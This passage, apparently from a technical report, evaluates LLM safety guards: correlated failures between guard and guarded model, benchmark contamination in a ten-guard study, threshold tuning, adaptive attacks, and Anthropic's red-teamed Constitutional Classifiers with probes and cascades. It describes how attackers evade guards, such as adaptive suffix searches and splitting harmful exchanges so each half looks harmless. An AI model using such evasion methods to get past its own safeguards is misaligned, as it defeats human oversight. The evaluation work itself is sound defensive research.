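An attacker who can download a guard can run such a search privately, for as long as they like. When OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard, Nolan asked several researchers about this for *OpenAI's new safety tools are designed to make AI models harder to jailbreak* (Nolan, 2025). David Krueger of the research institute Mila said that publication helps attackers as well as defenders. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expected it to cause problems in the short term but strengthen defences in the long run, because outside experts can study the guard too. Robert Trager of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative thought determined attackers would get through anyway, but that the release was still useful against everyone else. They disagree mostly about the time scale. A company that installs the guard unchanged bears the risk now, and it benefits from the research only if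 somebody retrains the guard.

Reading a score instead of free text also avoids failures caused by a guard not following its output format. Software that searches the guard's reply for a word such as "unsafe" depends on that format. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found two guards that sometimes wrote harmful content instead of a verdict.

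*SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea further. It asks a model to grade a prompt from 0 to 9, converts the logits of all ten digits into probabilities, and uses these to compute the average grade. It does this once for how malicious the prompt is and once for how harmless, subtracts the harmlessness grade from 9, and averages the two results. A prompt that gets 7 for malice and 3 for harmlessness scores (7 + 6) / 2 = 6.5. The score does not depend on which word the model happens to pick or on a list of keywords. But an attacker can still push a score down. Shieldstral, one of the five guards that Kanwat tested, returns only a score.

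Small text classifiers with fixed labels can't confuse policy with content, because their input contains no policy. They also can't write a reply. If a prompt tells such a model to ignore its instructions, the model classifies that order like any other text, and the order may well raise the score.

Choosing a small classifier removes the problem of prompt injection, but an attacker can still evade the classifier. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) trained a simple probe that distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones well, with an AUROC of 0.93. It blocked none of the prompts that an adaptive attacker produced, because the attack moved their scores into the range the probe gave to harmless text.

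### Must a guard share the weakness of the model it protects?

McCauley and Schulz (2025) got past the detectors in OpenAI's Guardrails toolkit, which are themselves language models, and concluded in *Same Model, Different Hat* that using language models as guards is "inherently flawed". They argue that if the same type of model writes the answers and judges their safety, an attacker can compromise both in the same way. They work for HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products.

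The argument is strongest when one model both answers requests and acts as the guard, since the same weights then produce both kinds of error. Even then, the two jobs differ, and an attack must use the same text to make the model comply with a request and to make the guard classify that text as safe. Wording that achieves the first may not help with the second, or may make the attack easier for the guard to detect.

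Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments contradict the strong version of the claim. They attacked Vicuna, an open chat model, with 100 harmful requests and let the attacker adapt to each defence. The attack succeeded on 74% of the requests without a guard, but on only 3% with an eight-billion-parameter guard that was also a language model. The guard therefore did not share most of the weaknesses that this attack exploited. However, the same guard let through 19% under another type of attack, even though the attacker had only a thirtieth of the search budget. This suggests that how much weakness two models share depends partly on the attacker and the method of attack.

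A guard can therefore be useful without being free of the guarded model's faults, provided the two do not usually fail together. Suppose the guarded model gives in to 5% of attacks, and the guard misses 5%. If the failures are independent, both happen on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of attacks. If they are correlated, the joint rate is

P(both) = p² + φp(1 − p)

where p is the failure rate of each model and φ (phi) is the correlation between their failures. It is 0 when failures are independent and 1 when both models fail on exactly the same attacks. With φ = 0.5 the formula gives 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475, or about 2.6%, which is ten times the independent rate.

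| Correlation φ | Attacks that beat both models | Share of the guarded model's failures that the guard stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 95% |
| 0.25 | 1.4% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 48% |
| 1 | 5% | 0% |

A guard that shares half of the weakness in this sense still stops about half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. That may well be worth paying for, but a customer who multiplied the two error rates would expect it to stop 95% of them. The guard's own miss rate is 5% in every row, so the difference between rows comes from how much the two sets of failures overlap.

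The formula applies where either model can stop the attack. It doesn't apply to OpenAI's arrangement, in which a small classifier passes only what it flags to a reasoning model, so an attack gets through if either model misses it. If each stage missed 5% of attacks, the two together would miss 9.75% if their failures were independent and 7.4% at φ = 0.5. The first stage therefore has to catch nearly everything in its area, even if it raises many false alarms.

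### How far language models fail together

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often guards fail together on actions that AI agents might propose, such as deleting a database. Four language models and a set of 174 fixed patterns judged 560 actions that they should have blocked. Two of the language models each missed 10.5%. If their failures had been independent, both would have missed the same 1.1% of actions, but both missed 5.2%, a φ of about 0.43. The patterns missed 13.4% on their own, but the patterns and one of those models both missed only 1.3%, almost exactly what independence predicts.

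The patterns are a weaker guard than this suggests, because they missed 53% of cases about cloud services and other subjects they were not written for. Adding patterns for that area lowered their overall miss rate by a fifth but did not improve protection, because the language models already caught every case the new patterns did. A guard's accuracy on its own is therefore a poor measure of how much protection it adds to other guards.

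In Yang's data, using a second judge from another company barely reduced the overlap. He converts each joint miss rate into the number of independent layers that would produce it. Two judges from the same company were equivalent to between 1.22 and 1.32 layers, and pairs that included a judge from DeepSeek were equivalent to between 1.26 and 1.34. One judge plus the patterns was equivalent to about two layers.

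Research outside security supports this. Kohli (2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, and individual pairs ranged from 0.161 to 0.603. A standard formula, k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), converts the number of models k and their average error correlation φ into a number of independent votes. Here it gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Adding more similar models could never raise the number of independent votes above about 2.6.

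*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The figure was higher for models from the same developer, and for more accurate models even when their developers and designs differed, so better guards may share more errors. This measure does not convert into φ, because a guard that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" has just one way to be wrong about a text. For a pair of guards, it matters only whether they are wrong about the same texts.

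This evidence does not show that language models share a particular defect, because two unrelated judges will both tend to fail on hard cases. Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the excess joint failures to difficulty, depending on how he measures it, and finds that the data are insufficient to determine what causes the rest. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice on an unguarded model. The two runs succeeded on much the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of the seven safeguards they tested was clearly more correlated. The distinction between a shared defect and shared difficulty matters to an operator mainly when choosing a remedy, because a differently built guard helps against a shared defect but may be no better on cases that are hard for every guard.

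Yang's and Kohli's figures also come from fixed collections, with nobody adapting to the guards. An attacker who knows the whole system can search for inputs on which every part fails, and a φ near zero on past traffic does not limit how many he finds. An operator also cannot predict the success rate of attacks on the whole system by attacking each guard separately. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that estimates built from separate measurements were too low in every case where they could confidently compare them with the success rate against the assembled system. The same method also underestimated false alarms, predicting that their seven safeguards together would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts when they actually refused 83%.

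## A test of ten guard models on familiar and unfamiliar prompts

Most published error rates for guards come from public collections of prompts. Developers can also train guards on those collections, and a guard trained on the test prompts will do better on them than on new ones. Researchers call this benchmark contamination. In November 2025 Richard Young, of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, looked for signs of it by testing ten guards on public prompts and on 145 new ones.

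### How the test worked

Young's study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, covers ten guards, including models from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI. One of the ten is a community-made variant of Llama Guard. The 1,445 prompts fall into 21 categories. By the study's totals, 1,300 prompts came from public collections, although its list of sources adds up to 100 more. The 1,300 consisted of 500 harmless messages to a chatbot, 700 jailbreaks already in circulation, and 100 plainly harmful requests from a collection called JailbreakBench. The other 145 prompts were new, and 135 of them were harmful. More than half of the new prompts presented a request as academic research or company business.

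Each guard judged each prompt once. A program searched the reply for a verdict such as "unsafe" or "yes" and compared that verdict with the prompt's label. Replies without a recognisable verdict seem to have counted as errors. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, for example, flagged 49.9% of the harmful prompts, passed 12.5%, and gave neither verdict on the remaining third or more.

Sometimes a guard answered the prompt as a chatbot would. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did this in 11.1% of its responses and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B in 13.6%. Some answers contained material the guards should have blocked, such as scripts for manipulating people, which Young considers worse than an ordinary miss. But the rates come from automated detection of long, conversational replies, so they include harmless ones, such as a guard playing a customer-service agent. In a firewall, the user would normally never see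 this text. The more practical problem is that the firewall has no verdict and must fail open or closed, as it must when a detector times out.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, followed by WildGuard-7B at 82.8% and IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B at 81.0%. None of the other seven guards exceeded 63%. About 65% of the prompts were harmful, so a program that flagged every prompt would have been more accurate than those seven.

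The larger version of Llama Guard 3, the model that Cloudflare chose in 2025, scored 48.4%. It passed 97.3% of the harmless prompts but caught only 21.8% of the harmful ones. This may be partly because some jailbreaks contain only instructions to play an unrestricted character, while Llama Guard checks for harmful subjects.

The instructions around the prompt also affected the scores. Young ran five of the guards with seven templates. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by one point, but the accuracy of Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, a wider spread than the gap between fourth and ninth place.

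### The fall on new prompts

Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Every guard tested lost accuracy, but Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points. Young concludes that buyers should judge guards mainly by how well they generalise, and suggests that Granite-Guardian may be a better choice than Qwen3Guard where new attacks are likely.

Part of the fall comes from the mix of prompts. Harmless prompts made up 38% of the public set but only 7% of the new one. A guard that labeled every prompt safe would score 38% on the first and 7% on the second, a drop of over 30 points that has nothing to do with unfamiliar attacks.

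The study's totals allow an estimate of how many harmful prompts each guard caught in each set. Qwen3Guard judged about 49 of the 145 new prompts correctly. If it did as well on the 10 harmless ones as on harmless prompts in general, it got about 9 of those right and caught about 40 of the 135 harmful ones, or 30%. The last two columns of the table give the same estimate for other guards.

| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public (estimate) | Harmful prompts caught, new (estimate) |
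|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 33% | 25% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

Llama Guard caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in each set, so its 26-point loss of accuracy almost disappears when only harmful prompts are counted. The losses for Qwen3Guard and the other two leading guards are real.

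A small gap is also a poor reason to choose a guard, because a guard that is inaccurate on both sets can have one. Random guessing would score 50% on both sets, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did only slightly better. The larger Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B was almost 29 points more accurate on the public prompts and about as accurate on the new ones, where the 2.8-point difference between the two models is well within the study's 8.2-point margin of error.

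### Contamination or harder prompts

Young suspects that the guards' training data included the public prompts, though he accepts that his study cannot prove it. The new prompts may instead have been harder, because many of them hide the harmful request in a plausible professional setting, while JailbreakBench prompts ask openly. Young changed the wording and the style together, so his results cannot separate the two explanations. A researcher could do so by writing new prompts in the blunt style of JailbreakBench and testing whether the guards still recognised them.

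His results give some support to the second explanation. Across all ten guards, the error rate was between 8.9% and 27.8% on the JailbreakBench categories but 56.9% on jailbreaks collected from the internet in 2022 and 2023. Both sets of prompts had been public for some time, so if prompts were easy mainly because they were available for training, the old jailbreaks should have been easy too.

Some of the labels are also debatable. One sample prompt asks which household chemicals people should never mix, and belongs to a borderline category that the study apparently labels as harmful. If so, a guard that allowed this question would be marked wrong, even though most customers would want it allowed. Young reports high agreement between the people who labelled the new prompts but does not say who they were. The study has one author and withholds its detailed attack templates, so outsiders cannot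 easily check the labels. Young also acknowledges that the new prompts may favour styles of attack he expected to work.

The difficulty of the new prompts could explain most of the drop in scores, and the study gives little direct evidence of contamination. Either way, a good score on JailbreakBench did not predict a good score on disguised requests. The cause still matters to a developer, because a contaminated test needs replacing, while a guard that misses disguised requests needs new training examples. Those examples may make it flag more questions from real researchers and security staff.

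*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports that an open detector called protectai-v2 got a perfect F1 score on 50 prompts that overlapped with public data, and an F1 of zero on 200 JailbreakBench prompts. Neves and colleagues take this as evidence of memorisation. But JailbreakBench's harmful prompts are direct requests with no injected instructions, so a detector trained on injections could miss all of them without having memorised anything. They also treat JailbreakBench as unseen, while Young uses it as his example of familiar material. Whether a collection is unseen depends on the particular guard's training data, which outsiders often cannot inspect.

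Choosing the threshold that gives the best score on the test prompts can also inflate that score, as GuardNet's results show. GuardNet, a set of three small neural networks, had an F1 of about 0.77 on the 50 prompts at the usual threshold of 0.5. Neves and colleagues then tried other thresholds and reached 0.92 at 0.65. On the 200 JailbreakBench prompts, its best F1 after another threshold search was 0.71, and at that setting it flagged 53% of the harmless prompts. Flagging every prompt would have given an F1 of 0.67, because half of them were harmful.

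Some guards are designed to recognise known attacks. *GuardrailAgent* describes a guard that compares each prompt with a store of about 2,400 known jailbreaks, then has a language model compare it with summaries of 30 research papers on attacks. It caught 93.9% of the test attacks on one model, while Llama Guard 4 caught 72.0% and OpenAI's moderation service 39.6%. Two of the attack types it caught every time were templates from a collection that had also supplied prompts for the store. Recognising these is useful because people reuse old jailbreaks, but it is weak evidence that the guard can catch new ones. The guard caught between 70% and 91% of attacks from two methods that rewrite each prompt repeatedly.

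### One threshold and three kinds of attack

*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a result can depend on which attacks the tester includes. The paper's guard turns a prompt into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, and a small classifier converts those into a probability that the prompt is harmful. By default, the guard blocks any prompt with a probability of 0.25 or more.

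Ahmed and colleagues tested the guard on three families of attack. At its default threshold, it caught all 60 harmful requests with computer-generated noise attached and all 100 requests in an encoding that the software decodes before classification, but none of the 60 requests hidden inside harmless-looking text. The average scores for the three families were 0.79, 0.63 and 0.05. With the threshold lowered to 0.04, the guard caught three quarters of the hidden requests, and at 0.03 it caught all of them.

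According to Ahmed and colleagues, the lower threshold produces no false alarms, because none of the 2,000 harmless test prompts scored above 0.027. This is hard to reconcile with their report that 95.2% of the prompts the same classifier flagged at the default threshold were harmful. That figure implies more than 100 false alarms on a test set of that size. Those harmless prompts must all have scored at least 0.25, so the lower threshold would flag them too. If the precision figure is right, the false positive rate at 0.03 is at least 5%, and a service with a million prompts a day would get about 50,000 false alarms daily.

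Ahmed and colleagues suggest using the lower threshold only for prompts with certain features, such as a research or educational purpose. That would limit total false alarms but concentrate them on students and researchers. The team also chose 0.03 after seeing how the 60 hidden requests scored, so the perfect result at that threshold doesn't show how well it would work on new attacks.

### Why a fixed list overstates security

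Even a perfect result on 60 samples leaves room for a good deal of failure. If a guard's true miss rate is p, the chance that it catches 60 attacks in a row is

(1 − p)⁶⁰

which is still 5% when p is about 4.9%. So the guard could miss one attack in 20 and have a small but realistic chance of a clean record. For zero errors in n trials, 3/n is a good approximation of this upper limit. With no false alarms on 2,000 harmless prompts, the false positive rate could still be as high as 0.15%, or 1,500 false alarms a day at the service with a million prompts.

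This calculation also assumes that future attacks resemble the sample. But an attacker can keep trying until something works. If a guard misses 5% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts gets through is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 40% for 10 attempts and 92% for 50. A real attacker may do better by learning from each refusal. A test with a fixed list tries each attack once and gives the attacker no feedback, so it is easier for the guard than real use. All eight defences in the evaluation that Munirathinam cites were weak against adaptive attackers.

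Several 2026 papers include adaptive tests of their own guards, but the guards' developers chose the attackers. *GuardrailAgent* describes a test in which a language model replaced words with synonyms for up to 20 rounds, stopping when a prompt no longer resembled anything in the store. Of 1,440 prompts, 232 got past the store, 48 got past the whole input check, and 20 (1.4%) produced a harmful answer. The original prompts had succeeded 4.9% of the time, so the rewriting made the attack weaker. An attacker who could choose between the original and rewritten versions would have succeeded at least 4.9% of the time. The rewriting was designed to evade only the store, not the language model behind it.

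Zhang and colleagues tested SelfGrader, the guard that grades prompts by number, by searching for a suffix that would make it give a low grade. None of the resulting prompts got through, but this is weak evidence that SelfGrader resists such attacks, because the same kind of search hardly helped against other guards either. Llama Guard let through 56.2% of the original jailbreaks and only 47.1% of those with the suffix.

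Their other adaptive test is more convincing because its attackers did well against Llama Guard. Three automated attackers, one limited to 200 queries per target, rewrote their prompts in response to feedback. They got harmful answers in 51% of cases with no guard, 43% with Llama Guard and 2.7% with SelfGrader. The low figure may not hold for a customer with a different model, because SelfGrader normally uses the guarded model to do the grading. On a fixed set of jailbreaks from the internet, SelfGrader let through 1.3% when it ran on Llama 3 and 55.2% when it ran on Vicuna, an older model. The Vicuna version also used a coarser scale.

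Kanwat's adaptive search, by contrast, got past the retrained guard almost every time. Nobody has run the same search against Kanwat's guard, SelfGrader and GuardrailAgent, so we cannot tell whether Kanwat's guard is worse than the other two. Attackers vary so much in strength between papers that we cannot use their adaptive results to rank the guards.

### What a buyer should ask for

False positive rates depend heavily on the prompts, so a buyer should measure them on its own traffic. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the guard SelfDefend flagged 3.7% of everyday instructions but 21% of harmless prompts that sound toxic. A hospital or a security company might receive many of the second kind. Reading the flagged prompts takes fairly little work, but to show that the rate is below 0.05%, a buyer would need about 6,000 harmless prompts with no false alarm, by the 3/n rule.

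The vendor should also report results on attacks that the guard's developers could not have trained on, such as prompts that outsiders wrote after training ended and kept private. The set should include harmless prompts in the same style. If every prompt that mentions a security audit is an attack, a guard can score well by blocking any mention of one. The buyer needs the miss rate and the false positive rate separately, at the threshold the buyer will use, because overall accuracy changes with the mix of attacks and harmless prompts. The vendor should fix that threshold before the test.

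Finally, the buyer should ask for a test by an adaptive attacker whom the vendor did not choose. The attacker can be a program or, as in the attacks on Anthropic's classifiers, people. The report should state the attacker's budget of queries, time and money, and whether the attacker could see scores or download the guard. It should count an attack as successful if any attempt within the budget worked, and include the original prompts among the attempts, so that a clumsy adaptation cannot make the guard look safer. The buyer should also ask how the same attacker did against a guard with known weaknesses. If the attacker failed there too, the attack success rate against the vendor's guard may be low mainly because the attacker was weak.

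## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: a guard tested and rebuilt

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, pays outsiders to attack its guards, describes the system to them, and publishes the results. Security researchers call such invited attacks red-teaming. The guards cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. On that subject, Anthropic's results are the strongest published evidence that a guard can withstand attackers who adapt to it.

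Anthropic designed the guards mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, because the threat it has in mind is a person without scientific training who wants to make such a weapon. That person needs detailed answers to a long series of questions and cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so a single leaked answer is of little use.

### Training data from a written constitution

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version, which began with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the guarded model may and may not help with. The constitution for chemical weapons permits explanations of school chemistry and household chemicals, but forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Without the list of permitted uses, the classifiers flag too many harmless questions.

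A language model that has not been trained to refuse requests then writes questions under each heading, with harmful and harmless answers. Other software paraphrases the examples, translates them and combines them with known jailbreak styles, and a model invents further attacks. Anthropic adds harmless conversations collected from contractors and fine-tunes language models on the whole set. Adding a rule requires new examples and retraining, which gpt-oss-safeguard does not need, although most of the process is automated.

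The first system had an input classifier and an output classifier. The input classifier worked much like Llama Guard. The output classifier's task was harder because a chat service displays an answer while the model is still writing it. After every token, the classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and the software stopped the answer if the estimate exceeded the threshold.

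To teach it this, Sharma and colleagues minimised

loss = λ · L + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ)

Here y is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if not, and pₜ is the classifier's estimate of y after t tokens. BCE, binary cross-entropy, is −log pₜ for a harmful answer and −log(1 − pₜ) for a harmless one, so it grows as pₜ moves away from y. L is the ordinary loss for predicting the next word. It regularises the training by discouraging the model from fitting the examples too closely, and λ is the weight given to L.

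In use, the software cannot take back a decision to stop, so the highest score so far is the one that matters. But if training used only the highest score, only one token per answer would receive a correction, and training could become unstable. The team therefore blended the two:

pₜ = (1 − ω) · sₜ + ω · max(s₁, …, sₜ)

where sₜ is the score at token t alone. Training starts with ω at 0, which uses each token's own score, and raises it to 1 by three quarters of the way through.

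### Thousands of hours of attacks

Anthropic recruited attackers through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (programs that pay people for finding flaws). It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 were active. They tried to get the guarded model to answer ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a report. A language model graded each answer against key points taken from an unguarded model's answers. An answer counted if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the attackers spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

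None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions at that level, though nine answered more than six. When the answers had to be as detailed as an unguarded model's, no report answered more than five, and no attacker answered more than six across all their reports combined. Sharma and colleagues think that the most successful reports mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading.

One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak until the team found a fault in the surrounding software. The output classifier had correctly flagged the answer, but harmful text still got out because the software kept sending up to 128 tokens after the flag.

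The system in this test was also far too strict for general use, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. At that setting, a sample of the attackers' prompts succeeded about 14% of the time against a model protected only by its own training, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. So the output classifier stopped about three quarters of the attacks that had passed the input classifier.

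Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted subjects and new thresholds. They tested it with computer-generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's later summary, the share of jailbreaks that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals on 5,000 sampled Claude.ai conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Refusals rose more on questions about chemistry. The classifiers also increased the computation needed to produce answers by 23.7%.

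The paper's two main results therefore come from different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking a system that refused 44% of traffic. The system with a refusal rate customers could tolerate was tested against a fixed collection of attacks. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week-long online demonstration. Four participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's summary also lists one universal jailbreak against the first generation of classifiers.

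### Judging the answer together with the prompt

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report further attacks on the two-classifier design. The target was their own implementation, set to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats. The attackers tried to get answers to eight questions this time. They found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, which the paper defines as attacks that get answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and these took the attackers an average of 27 hours each, by their own estimates.

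The design was weak because each classifier judged only half of the conversation, so an attacker could make each half look harmless on its own. These attacks also made the guarded model less capable, lowering its accuracy on a test of graduate-level science from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in another. This makes the attacks less useful to someone trying to build a weapon, but the difference between the two results suggests that attackers could find other methods that weaken the model less.

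Cunningham and colleagues replaced both classifiers with a single "exchange classifier". It first scores the prompt alone. Then, as the guarded model writes, it scores each new batch of tokens together with the prompt and everything written so far. The software stores the classifier's earlier computations to avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for each batch. The team used the existing input classifier instead of training a new model, because it worked well when given both the prompt and the response.

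The attackers found two high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, about half the rate for the older design, which had 13 in 695,000. One of the two yielded answers to all eight questions and took 100 hours to find. The older design was protecting Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the newer one Claude Opus 4, so the comparison is imperfect. Cunningham and colleagues expect the difference in models to matter little because, in the earlier work, robustness depended mainly on the classifiers.

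The new guard gave better protection but needed 50% more computing power than the old one, because a larger model replaced the small output classifier and had to score every answer.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, and a small model can recognize that, so the next version uses a "cascade" much like OpenAI's. A small exchange classifier scores all traffic and sends whatever it flags to a larger one. A false alarm in the first stage doesn't bother the user, so the team could set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in its internal collection.

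The first-stage model costs about a third as much to run as the larger second-stage model and passes it about 10% of traffic. If the second-stage model costs 1 unit per exchange, the cascade costs 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units on average, and the first stage accounts for about 77% of that. The new version cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier. A newer model and a faster pipeline alone cut the cost by a factor of three.

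Attackers in the bounty programme found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts, almost the same rate as for the single classifier, and none of the five produced detailed answers to all the questions. But Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty result therefore shows only what the participants could do with the time and tools they had.

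### A probe that scores every token

Since the first stage accounted for most of the cost, Cunningham and colleagues looked for something cheaper to put there. They chose a linear probe. At each token t it computes

zₜ = W · ψₜ + b

pₜ = σ(zₜ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ))

ψₜ (psi) is a long list of the guarded model's activations at that token, joined together from all its layers. W is an equally long list of weights, which training adjusts, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and adds b. The sum zₜ is a logit, and the function σ converts it into a probability. A logit of 0 gives 0.5.

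The guarded model already computes the activations when it writes its answer, so the probe adds very little computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues using Google's Gemma models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate four-billion-parameter classifier needs about eight billion, some 21,000 times as many.

A probe that judges every token separately will sometimes produce one high score for no good reason, and one is enough to stop an answer. The team therefore trained it on the average of the last M logits:

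z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M

with M set to 16. If 15 tokens have a logit of −2 and one has a logit of 10, the average is −1.25, and the probe still rates the text as probably harmless. In production, the software uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it then has to store only one number.

A harder problem is that each training label applies to a whole exchange. Two conversations may begin with the same harmless chemistry question, and only one of them may turn to weapons later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 on the shared opening, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving some positions more weight than others:

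loss = Σₜ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ))

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ / τ)

The sums run over all positions with a full window of M tokens. The second formula, called a softmax, gives more weight to positions with higher smoothed logits, and the weights add up to 1. The temperature τ controls how much the weights differ. A value near 0 concentrates the loss on the position with the highest smoothed logit, and a very large value weights all positions almost equally. The team used τ = 1.

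Suppose an exchange has three positions, with smoothed logits of −3, −3 and 2. The weights are about 0.007, 0.007 and 0.987. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is 0.17, compared with 2.07 if all three positions counted equally, so scoring the opening as harmless adds very little to the loss. If the exchange is harmless, the loss is 2.10 instead of 0.74, so a confident false alarm carries a large penalty. This weighting suits a guard that can end an answer because of one high score.

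Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work they had kept out of the training data. The best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks. It did better than the small first-stage classifier and almost as well as the larger second-stage one, with all three set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. It did worse without the smoothing, without the weighting, or with fewer layers. However, it flagged more harmless scientific questions than the external classifiers did. WildChat consists of general conversations, so a threshold set on it gives little assurance that chemists' harmless questions will get through.

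### Combining the two scores

The final system uses the probe twice. The probe scores every exchange during writing, and if its score passes a threshold, the software sends the exchange to an external classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The decision then depends on a weighted average of the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier −3, the result is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, so a strongly negative classifier score can outweigh a probe score that moderately suggests harm, and the reverse is also possible. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights for their experimental pairs using the same data they tested the pairs on, which can inflate results, but equal weights did almost as well.

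In December 2025, the team ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, recording its verdicts without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic. Anthropic says the system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to serve Claude Opus 4 traffic.

The table compares the four systems, with computing cost relative to the oldest.

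| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 attempts | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe and external classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

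The 0.073% in the first row is not comparable to the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025. They measured the rise in refusals on 5,000 sampled conversations, with a guard against chemical weapons. Cunningham and colleagues measured 0.073% on live traffic, with their own implementation of the older design and a stricter limit on false alarms. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, which is the fall from 0.38% to 0.05%. Measured from 0.073%, the drop is about 32%. The final system also refuses more than the two before it, which may explain some of its robustness.

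The computing savings are much better established than the improvement in refusals. The savings are large and follow from the design, and an operator can measure them directly.

### How much one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts proves

At the oldest system's rate, attackers would have found about 0.01871 × 198 = 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in the final system. They found one. If such discoveries occur at random at a constant rate, the Poisson formula gives the chance of finding one or none when the average is 3.7:

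P(0 or 1) = e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 0.12

So even if the final system were no better than the oldest, a result this good would occur about 12% of the time. The oldest system's rate is estimated from only 13 discoveries, and accounting for that uncertainty raises the figure to about 15%. The final system is probably more robust, but this count doesn't establish that.

The count also does not show that the probe improved on the cascade. At the cascade's rate, attackers would have found an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none about 48% of the time.

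The evidence for judging prompt and answer together is better, because all three newer systems do it and their results can be combined. Attackers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts on those three systems, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the oldest one. If the true rates were equal, a difference at least this favourable to the newer systems would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

All these calculations assume that attempts were independent, but they were not. The attackers of the final system made 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or nearly two a minute, so many were presumably automated or small variations on each other. One skilled person could also have made several of the discoveries. Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions before testing the cascade, raised the top reward to $35,000 and began giving attackers practice questions with the grading criteria.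 Those changes probably helped the attackers of the two newest systems. If so, the improvement was larger than the counts indicate.

Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the one successful attack on this system took 30 hours, longer than the quickest success against any other system. But a quick success is more likely among 13 successes than when there is only one.

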